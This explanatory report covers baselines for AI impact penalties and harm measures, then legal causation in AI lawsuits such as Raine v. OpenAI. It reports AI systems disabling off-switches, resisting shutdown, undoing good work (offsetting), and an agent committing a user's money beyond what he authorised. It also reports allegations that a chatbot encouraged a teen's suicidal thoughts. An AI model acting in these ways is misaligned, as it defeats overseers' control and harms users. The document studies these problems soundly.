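Disagreements between human reviewers and an AI can help an organization choose which cases to send to an expert, but they don't show who is wrong. Suppose human reviewers unfairly reject 20% of good applications from small companies. An AI that copied them perfectly would reject the same 20% and add no marginal risk, while a fairer AI would disagree with them more often and could look riskier. If the organization sends only disagreements to an expert, the expert will never see the good applications that both the human and the AI rejected.

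## Baselines written into an agent's own objective

Benchmarks like Waymo's are used to evaluate a machine after it has acted. A designer can also write the baseline into the machine's objective, so that the comparison affects each action it chooses. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to collect as much reward as it can, and the designer decides what earns reward. If a robot's reward depends only on how fast it carries a box across a room, it will knock over a vase that stands on the shortest path, because the objective includes no penalty for doing so.

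A designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would also have to do so for spilled paint, deleted files and everything else that might go wrong. An impact penalty is meant to cover all of these at once by lowering the agent's reward when it changes the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that this should help because our surroundings are already fairly good by our own standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

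But the world also changes without the robot. Clocks tick and people eat their lunch, so the designer has to specify the world from which the robot should not depart. Most proposals have the same form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state of the world is from the baseline, and β sets how much that distance matters. With a moderate β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large, but it will walk around the vase, because the shortcut saves only a second or two.

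### The world in which nobody switched the AI on

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed comparing the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. The proposal concerned an AI so powerful that an innocent goal could become dangerous. For example, a spam filter might shut down the internet because that would stop all spam. The AI's objective is U = u − μR, where u is the reward for the task, R is the penalty for differences between the two worlds, and μ is the penalty's weight.

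The comparison needs some chance that the AI stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the case where the signal gets through and ¬X for the case where it does not. One version of the penalty is then

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w is a list of millions or billions of measurements that would describe a possible world w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. P(V_w | X) is the probability of that list if the AI is switched on, and P(V_w | ¬X) is its probability if the AI stays off. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any list. If switching on the AI raises the probability of one list from 1% to 4%, R is at least 0.03. The individual measurements don't need to matter to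 anyone, because the hope is that an AI could not take over the world without changing some of them.

Substitutes are a problem for this baseline, much as the rival chatbot was in the fraud case. If the AI failed to start, its designers would probably switch it on again, so the "world without the AI" would contain the same AI a few minutes later. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest making the AI disregard later attempts to start it.

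A second difficulty is that useful work has consequences. Even the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or the future of AI. The designers could start with a very large μ, so that the AI does nothing, then lower μ until the AI becomes useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

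Small impacts can also add up, as they did for companies that each stayed within a limit on marginal risk. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a beneficial case, in which one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid and another calculates the vertical one. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so a correct coordinate has almost no impact, and both AIs can supply one, which together save the Earth. Two contributions that are harmless separately could cause a disaster in the same way.

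### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

Later researchers tested simpler versions in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
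- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, with all its earlier actions left as they were.

One of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds is a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer, who will eat it at the end of the belt. The agent has to reach a goal square and can do so just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Under the starting-state baseline, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change to the world, so the agent earns more by taking the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. They call this interference. The inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

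In another gridworld the belt carries a vase, which will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Suppose the agent loses one point for each step of this departure, and 15 steps remain after the rescue. The agent ends with 35 points if it leaves the vase alone, but 47 if it puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks three steps later. Krakovna and colleagues use the term offsetting for when an agent collects its reward and then undoes the good it did.

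Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when the rescue happens. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so putting it back would count as a new change and bring a second penalty. With a penalty of one point per change, the agent earns 49 points if it leaves the vase alone and 48 if it puts the vase back.

A baseline that restarts at every step can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, the agent's latest action no longer affects whether it breaks. Researchers therefore simulate the future with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare the outcomes. They call these simulations inaction rollouts.

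### How the penalties measure distance

An obvious measure of distance is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. But once it has done anything irreversible the answer is no, so breaking a hundred vases costs the same as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many options the agent has lost, which they call relative reachability:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

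In this formula, s_t is the current state at step t, and s′_t is the baseline state. S is the set of all possible states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state s in S. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise it equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the fastest route and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If outcomes are random, it is the average of γ^N. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.729. With γ = 1, there is no discount, so every state the agent can reach scores 1 if outcomes are not random.

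Because the penalty uses the larger of the difference and zero, the agent is penalized for losing options but not rewarded for gaining new ones. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and the vase is intact in five of them. Without a discount, breaking the vase makes those five unreachable, so the penalty is 5/10, or 0.5. If pushing a box into a corner makes two states unreachable, the penalty is only 0.2.

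Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who introduced the stepwise baseline, measure how an action affects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method is called attainable utility preservation:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The agent is in state s and is considering action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. R(s, a) is the reward for the actual task. The designer also supplies auxiliary goals, numbered by i, and both sums run over all of them. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing by Scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

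For example, suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing now. An action that changes these values to 7 and 8 has a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5, and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. If the action earns a task reward of 1 and λ is 0.67, the agent receives 1 − 0.67 × 5/16, or about 0.79.

The agent still incurred a penalty for the change, even though the second goal became easier. An off-switch shows why penalizing gains can be useful. If doing nothing means being shut down, disabling the switch greatly increases what the agent could achieve. Turner and colleagues' formula penalizes that increase heavily, whereas a formula that counted only losses would not penalize it at all.

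### What happened in the gridworlds

In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, a penalty with the wrong baseline did much worse than no penalty. The researchers scored each agent from 0, for the undesirable behavior, to 1, for the best possible performance, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either of the other baselines. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0.

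Offsetting also depended on the distance measure. With undiscounted relative reachability, the agent did not offset even under the inaction baseline, because that measure ignores reversible changes. The agent can always put a rescued vase back on the belt, so the rescue carried no penalty to offset.

Turner and colleagues ran their method in five gridworlds and changed one design choice at a time. The table shows whether each version of the agent got the best outcome.

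| Baseline | Does not trap a crate in a corner | Does not bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Does not put the rescued vase back | Does not block a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

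The stepwise version succeeded in all five, but only when the agent could plan ahead with an accurate model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, disabled the off-switch, as did a version that penalized only losses. Encouragingly, the auxiliary goals did not have to resemble anything a person cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five of these goals were enough in the crate world.

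Gridworld experiments are good evidence about incentives because they isolate one unwanted incentive at a time, but they are weak evidence that the penalties would work elsewhere. The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in much larger environments, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulation of what would happen if the agents did nothing.

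### When doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this assumption fails for an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash. The crash would also spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes the agent for steering safely if a moment's inaction would make a crash unavoidable, because steering then greatly changes what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing.

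The inaction baseline doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that if an agent takes over from a human while the car is moving, doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash. They argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Experts could write one, such as following the road, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

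In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that the baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. If the default outcome is bad, it isn't a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. An agent that compared the world with a safe one instead would have a reason to interfere with other people's choices whenever those choices looked risky.

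Each view suits a different kind of agent. A cleaning robot that passes a conveyor belt is not responsible for what the belt carries, so "what would happen anyway" is a sensible baseline for it. A car's passengers depend on whoever is driving, so letting go of the wheel does not count as leaving the world alone. The baseline for a driving agent should probably be a competent driver, but the designer then has to describe competent driving instead of relying on a general penalty.

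Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. On its own, this bonus would encourage interference, because the agent could keep more tasks possible by taking food from someone about to eat it. They therefore imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start, and the real agent earns the bonus for a task only to the extent that both agents could complete it. Under the baseline policy the person eats the food, so the second agent could not complete tasks that require it, and the real agent gains no bonus by taking it.

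They also defined an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, when the task reward is removed and only the bonus remains, some policy earns more than the baseline policy does from the same starting point. They proved that their method removes this incentive in worlds without chance.

The same paper argues against the stepwise baseline with the example of an agent that leaves a house to go to a shop. If the agent leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing further. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome. Closing the door doesn't remove that penalty, so the agent walks away and the vase breaks. If the baseline runs from the start, the agent still has a reason to close the door,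 because there it never opened the door and the vase is intact.

But a baseline that runs from the start also makes the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both undo an effect of the agent's own earlier action. People approve only of closing the door, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was just a means of getting to the shop. Neither baseline includes that distinction. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline that lets the agent close the door without encouraging it to break the vase.

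One possible solution is to run the baseline from the start and keep rewarding the agent as long as the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Some tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

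They also describe a chaotic world, where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. A robot that crosses a street may alter next month's weather, and an agent with a very good model of the world could foresee this. Almost everything it did would then count as a large impact. The agent would do nothing if the penalty weight were high, but a low weight might not prevent real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to avoid this by using coarse measurements, but these can still detect some chaotic effects, such as a change in the weather.

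### Recent work on impact penalties

*Low impact agency* (2023), a review, found many unsolved problems in both defining and achieving low impact. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because, as Turner and colleagues argued, it penalizes the agent only once for each action and not at all for inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but compares each action with a designated "baseline action", which need not be inaction. The baseline can therefore be a safer default where one exists, but someone still has to choose it.

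Penalties can also make agents passive. *RLVP* (2026) studies penalties for violations that a program can check, which are easier to define than impact. When the researchers trained agents on such a penalty without any reward for the task, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They call this the inaction trap, and recommend penalizing only actions, not omissions, and always keeping the task reward. This is sensible advice for most software agents but not for one driving a car, where failing to act can cause harm.

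*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people around it. Suppose a delivery robot parks across a doorway that it never uses. It can still pursue all its own goals, so the penalty may be close to zero, even though a person in a wheelchair can no longer leave the building. The paper proposes first ruling out actions that harm the people affected, then letting the agent pursue its own objective.

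*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a separate proposal, from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, for agents that can hand any decision to a person. The baseline is the performance to expect from an agent that always does so. For a car, this would mean comparing the agent with a human driver instead of an empty seat. The paper stresses that this baseline is for judging how well an agent performs, whereas the baselines in impact penalties are for measuring how much the agent changes its environment.

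### Penalizing harm instead of change

An impact penalty can charge an agent for helping people, because curing a patient changes the world too. Richens and colleagues penalize only harm, which they define relative to a default action:

harm = the average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U(actual) is how well off the person is after the agent's action, and U(default) is how well off they would have been after the default action. The average covers every possible outcome. If the person is at least as well off as under the default, the harm is zero, not negative, so a gain to one patient can't cancel a loss to another. A matching formula defines benefit, and benefit minus harm equals the difference in average outcomes between the agent's action and the default.

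The mild drug and the risky drug from the start of this report show how the formula works. Richens and colleagues assume that three independent facts about a patient settle what happens:

- Half of patients are robust and recover without treatment.
- The mild drug doesn't work for 40% of patients. It saves everyone else, and robust patients survive on it anyway.
- The risky drug kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it and cures everyone else.

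The earlier figures follow from these facts. On the mild drug, 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of patients die, so 80% survive, the same share as on the risky drug. Compared with no treatment, the risky drug harms only patients who are both allergic and robust, who make up 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of all patients.

If the mild drug is the default instead, the risky drug harms every allergic patient whom the mild drug would have kept alive, which is 16% of all patients (0.2 × 0.8). The table gives the number of patients harmed per 100 for each combination.

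| Default action | Harm from no treatment | Harm from the mild drug | Harm from the risky drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The mild drug | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| The risky drug | 40 | 16 | 0 |

The figure of 16 depends on the allergy being independent of the other two facts. If the allergic patients were exactly those who would die on the mild drug, the risky drug would harm nobody relative to the mild one. If the mild drug would have saved every allergic patient, the risky drug would harm 20 in 100.

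The default can also change which drug an AI system prescribes. Richens and colleagues' objective is the patient's expected outcome minus λ times the harm. With λ = 1 and no treatment as the default, the mild drug scores 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 and the risky drug scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the system prescribes the mild drug. If the risky drug is the default, the mild drug scores 0.64 and the risky drug scores 0.8, so the system prescribes the risky drug. A hospital that already prescribes the risky drug and makes its current practice the default could therefore build a preference for the more dangerous drug into its software.

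A default also separates losses that an agent causes from losses that would have happened anyway. In another example, Alice has invested $80 in the stock market and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. An assistant that dislikes risk never chooses the guaranteed $10. If it dislikes risk strongly enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's ordinary swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, takes the $10 if the weight on harm is at least about 12.

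Richens and colleagues also applied their penalty to a statistical model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, with no dose as the default. Near the most effective dose, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm. A somewhat lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

They give no general rule for choosing the default, but their examples suggest that it often follows from somebody's duties. If clinical guidelines require a doctor to give the mild drug and the doctor gives nothing, the natural default is the mild drug, and the doctor's inaction harms 30 patients in 100. For a passing stranger with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment, so a stranger who walks on has failed to help but has harmed nobody.

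### A default outcome in place of a default action

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines a person's default utility as how well off they could reasonably expect to be. On this account, an action harms someone if they end up below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The paper's definition of causation is broader than the but-for test.

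In one of their examples, a diner leaves no tip. In the United States, where a waiter can expect a tip, the default utility includes it, so the diner harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same act harms nobody. The events and the money are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the default.

Beckers and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its makers assume the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. Suppose his utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after the collision. If the default is that he is unhurt, the car harmed him. But they call harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore argue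 that steering into the fence was justified, because the only alternative was to do nothing and crash.

Bob replies that the car could have warned him, and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, there was a third option with a utility of 1, and the car strictly harmed him. Richens and colleagues' formula likewise gives a harm of max(0, 0 − 0.5), or zero, if the default is doing nothing, and 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, if the default is a warning. Bob and the manufacturer agree on what the car did and how badly he was hurt, but they disagree about what else the car could have done and what Bob would have done if warned.

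Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful, because it is compared with itself. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction to the drug, the obvious default is the treatment the guidelines recommend, so the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be safe or right. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection only if the analyst notices that the guidelines are the wrong default for that question.

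Richens and colleagues have their own objection to the default utility. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, a patient who dies on the mild drug has been harmed if the risky drug was available and would have saved them. The mild drug therefore harms 16 patients in 100, although it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would. Richens and colleagues accept that this strict standard may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which drug will save which patient. But it is a strange way to describe the dangers of a medicine, because any drug would count as more harmful whenever a company released another that worked for different people.

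Comparing an outcome with a default can also miss a wrong that someone else has put right. Suppose a thief takes $50 from a man's account and a colleague, out of pity, gives him $50. He has as much money as he expected to have, so the first condition fails and the theft counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues' basic formula also gives zero harm, because without the theft there would have been no gift. A second version of their formula removes the theft but keeps the gift, which gives the intuitive answer of $50. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom, because an analyst who chooses which later events stay fixed can often choose the verdict too.

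## What the but-for test removes: the breach or the AI

Courts allow less freedom in choosing which events stay fixed, because they tie the comparison to an accusation. Anyone who sues for negligence has to say what the defendant did carelessly, and the court imagines what would have happened if only that had been corrected.

A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it by failing to meet it. The breach must also have been a factual cause of the injury, and the injury must be a foreseeable kind of result. The baseline matters most for factual cause, which courts usually decide with the but-for test, asking whether the injury would have occurred without the breach.

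In *New York Central Railroad v. Grimstad*, an American case from 1920, a barge captain fell overboard and drowned. His wife ran for a rope, but he had gone under by the time she came back. The jury found his employer, the railroad, careless for keeping no life preservers on the barge. The appeals court still ruled for the railroad because nothing showed that his wife would have reached a life preserver and thrown it to him in time. The captain would have survived if the railroad had owned no barges, but the court had no reason to consider that possibility because owning a barge was not careless.

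Under the same rule, a court hearing a lawsuit over AI usually has to compare the AI with a safer one, and only rarely with no AI. Section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, requires "tortious conduct" to be a factual cause of the harm. Conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Running a chatbot is not tortious in itself, so the court removes only what was wrong with the way the company ran it, rather than everything the company did.

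The legal scholar Richard Wright called this requirement tortious-aspect causation in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). A plainer name is breach-specific causation, because the breach itself must have made the difference. Suppose a company carelessly leaves its customer records unencrypted, and its chatbot gives a customer a bad recipe that makes him ill. The chatbot is a but-for cause of the illness, but the company's carelessness is not, because encrypting the records would not have changed the recipe. Without Wright's requirement, one lapse could make a company liable for any harm its product caused.

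With AI agents, it can be hard to find when something went wrong. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao proposes that courts search the agent's log for the point at which it departed from the task its user had authorized. Here that point is the agreement to pay, so the natural comparison is with an agent that emailed its user to ask before committing his money. That agent would still have contacted the organizers for him, whereas removing the agent altogether would remove that contact too.

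### One injury under five claims

The imagined world depends on the legal claim, even when the injury is the same. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure medicine. The chatbot wrongly tells her she can, and she ends up in hospital. The table shows five accusations she could make against the company. The percentages are invented.

| Her accusation | What the court changes | Chance that she would still have fallen ill | But-for cause? |
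|---|---|---|---|
| The company carelessly skipped a test of drug questions | The company runs the test and responds sensibly to the results | 58% | No |
| The design was unsafe | The chatbot looks up drug combinations in a published list | 10% | Yes |
| The company gave no warning | The same chatbot tells users to check with a pharmacist | 70% | No |
| The company was careless to release the chatbot at all | This chatbot is missing, but pharmacists, leaflets and other chatbots remain | 30% | Yes |
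| The activity is so dangerous that the company must pay even if it was careful | The company does not carry on the activity | 30% | Yes |

In a civil case, the injured person usually has to show that her account is more likely true than not. She therefore proves but-for causation when the chance that she would have fallen ill anyway is below 50%.

Her claim about testing is weaker than it looks, because a test would have protected her only if it revealed the problem, the company tried to fix it, and the fix covered this pair of drugs. If each step has a 75% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, all three succeed only 42% of the time. Her claim about the warning depends on whether she would have read it and called a pharmacist. Causation is easier to defend for her claim about the design, because a better design doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation.

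Removing the whole chatbot, rather than only its defect, does not always help the plaintiff. Suppose that without this chatbot she would probably have asked a rival company's, which makes the same mistake. She might then have had an 80% chance of falling ill even without the release, so her claim based on the release would fail. Her design claim would still succeed, because the baseline for that claim is a world in which she asks this company's chatbot and gets the right answer.

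The table's last row describes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. These are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, so a court would be unlikely to apply this rule to answering drug questions. Liability does not depend on carelessness, so there is no breach to correct, and the but-for comparison removes the whole activity.

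Strict product liability is different, despite the similar name. The injured person must still prove a defect, and the court compares the product with a version that lacks it. In design claims, many American states require proof of a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the company could practicably have sold. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from December 9, 2026, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in a study of mock jurors. Injured people will not have to prove carelessness under that rule, but courts will still usually compare the product with a safer one.

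### Whether releasing a model can be careless

The fourth row of the table is the most contested for advanced AI. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming 2027), legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is too narrow for the most serious risks. He thinks courts tend to ask whether a developer omitted an available precaution and are unlikely to ask whether it should have built or released such a system at all. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe, there may be no such precaution. Weil therefore wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity.

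Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability and would ask whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing the model. He thinks negligence takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to people other than the developer.

Suppose a developer expects a profit of $100 million from a model, other people would gain another $400 million from it, and accidents would cost strangers $200 million. No known precaution would reduce that cost. The release would do $300 million more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would still hold the model back, because it would pay for all the harm and keep only a fifth of the benefit. Under negligence, a court could weigh the whole $500 million against the harm and find the release reasonable, which makes this the strongest case for Ramakrishnan's argument.

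Weil's case is strongest if other people would gain $50 million from the release instead of $400 million, with the other numbers unchanged. The release would then do $50 million more harm than good. Strict liability would still stop it, and so would negligence if courts examined the decision to release. But if courts looked only for missing precautions, they would find none, and the developer would release the model and keep its $100 million.

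The disagreement is therefore partly about what judges and juries will do. Weil's prediction seems more likely for ordinary cases, because a plaintiff can point to a missing filter far more easily than she can add up everything a general-purpose model does for society. A court could more easily find the release itself careless if the company's own tests had already shown an unacceptable danger, because the company's records would supply much of the evidence.

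Ramakrishnan sees a danger in that too, since liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He concludes that lawsuits cannot replace regulation before release. He also wants courts to let some plaintiffs reach a jury without separate evidence of a breach, for example when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it. This would implicitly change the baseline, because with no particular lapse to correct, the obvious comparison is with a model that behaved properly, and the harm would then nearly always have been avoided.

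### What the parents allege in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and came between him and his family.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, the parents describe several ways OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer. Their design claims rest on a version of ChatGPT that refuses to discuss self-harm and automatically ends such conversations. They allege that OpenAI's guidelines required refusals from July 2022 until May 2024, when the company replaced the rule five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Under the new guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to offer support and crisis resources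 but not "change or quit the conversation". The parents say OpenAI weakened the guidelines again in February 2025, two months before Adam's death.

The alternative design in a lawsuit is often hypothetical, but here the parents have evidence that a safer design was possible. They can point to OpenAI's own earlier rule and to the automatic refusals that, they allege, it still used for requests involving copyrighted material. Restoring the old rule might not have been enough, however, because guidelines describe how a company wants a model to behave, and the model might have stopped following the rule. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

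An automatic cut-off would avoid much of that difficulty because it would not depend on the model's judgment. The parents allege that OpenAI's separate moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safety device ever intervened. If so, a cut-off set at 90% could have ended a conversation many times. The parents would still have to show that this would probably have saved him, and that he would not have started another conversation.

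For the claims about warnings, the baseline could be the same ChatGPT with warnings added. The parents say that warnings about dependency and failing safeguards would have let them monitor or prevent their son's use, and would have made him more skeptical. The comparison therefore depends on what the family would have done. The parents can describe that themselves, although a jury would know that they were looking back after his death.

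Their negligence claim also argues that there should have been better testing, age verification and parental controls. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible. A later launch would not by itself have changed much. The model came out in May 2024 and Adam began confiding in ChatGPT that November, so he might still have met the same model if the launch had been delayed by a few months.

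The extra months would matter if OpenAI had used them to find and fix the problem. The parents cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, which they read as showing that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked one question, but only 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges. Longer tests before launch might have exposed the weakness. As with the drug questions, the parents would also need to show that OpenAI would have acted on the results and that the change would have helped their son.

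### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot that he'd had serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

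The point about earlier risk factors fits best with a comparison to a world without ChatGPT, where OpenAI can argue that Adam was already in danger. The parents compare his death with what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused, stopped or warned. Both could be right, because someone who was in danger before using ChatGPT might still have survived with a safer version. His earlier condition doesn't defeat the parents' claim by itself, but it is relevant evidence, because the greater the danger from other causes, the harder it is to show that one change would have saved him.

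The 100 directions to seek help bear more directly on the parents' comparison. If so many had no effect, OpenAI can fairly doubt that more would have. This argument is weaker against the claim that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations, because directions given during a conversation are poor evidence of what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended it. An abrupt refusal might also have left him more isolated. Evidence about how people in crisis respond to refusals would help a jury more than a count of the messages.

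OpenAI also says he got information elsewhere, including from another AI service. This raises a separate problem, because a second source might have been enough on its own.

A remark by Altman shows how easy it is to confuse the two baselines. The parents quote his estimate, from a September 2025 interview, that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. Without a comparison, the figure measures neither how many deaths ChatGPT caused nor how many it failed to prevent. Someone whom the chatbot fails to save is no worse off than in a world without ChatGPT, but may have lost a chance to live that a chatbot built by a careful company would have given them. The parents object to Altman's talk of saving people because they allege that ChatGPT made their son's situation worse, which would be harm under either baseline.

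### What a substantial factor is

In each of these claims, the parents say OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in their son's death. California's standard jury instructions open with this phrase rather than the but-for test. They define it as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

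In most cases, this test still requires but-for causation, although it can sound much easier to prove. Under another sentence in the instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave that sentence out in some cases where several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm.

Under California's basic negligence instruction, jurors must also decide whether the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor, so they have to consider what was careless about ChatGPT, not just whether ChatGPT played a part. The difference could decide a case, because jurors might easily agree that thousands of messages contributed to a death yet doubt that a warning on the sign-up page would have prevented it.

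No jury had decided these questions for the Raines by the autumn of 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits, including theirs, and paused them until a trial judge took over. *Case Update*, by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, says the lawsuits all allege a defect in GPT-4o. The cases can therefore share a baseline, an imagined chatbot without that defect, but each family will still have to show what that chatbot would have changed for one person.

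One person's conversations with a chatbot can require two comparisons. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT, and a safer chatbot might have prevented both deaths or only one. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that a state lawsuit concerns ChatGPT's contribution to her death and a federal lawsuit concerns its contribution to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal case, doubting that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it.

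### Garcia, and the suits by the states

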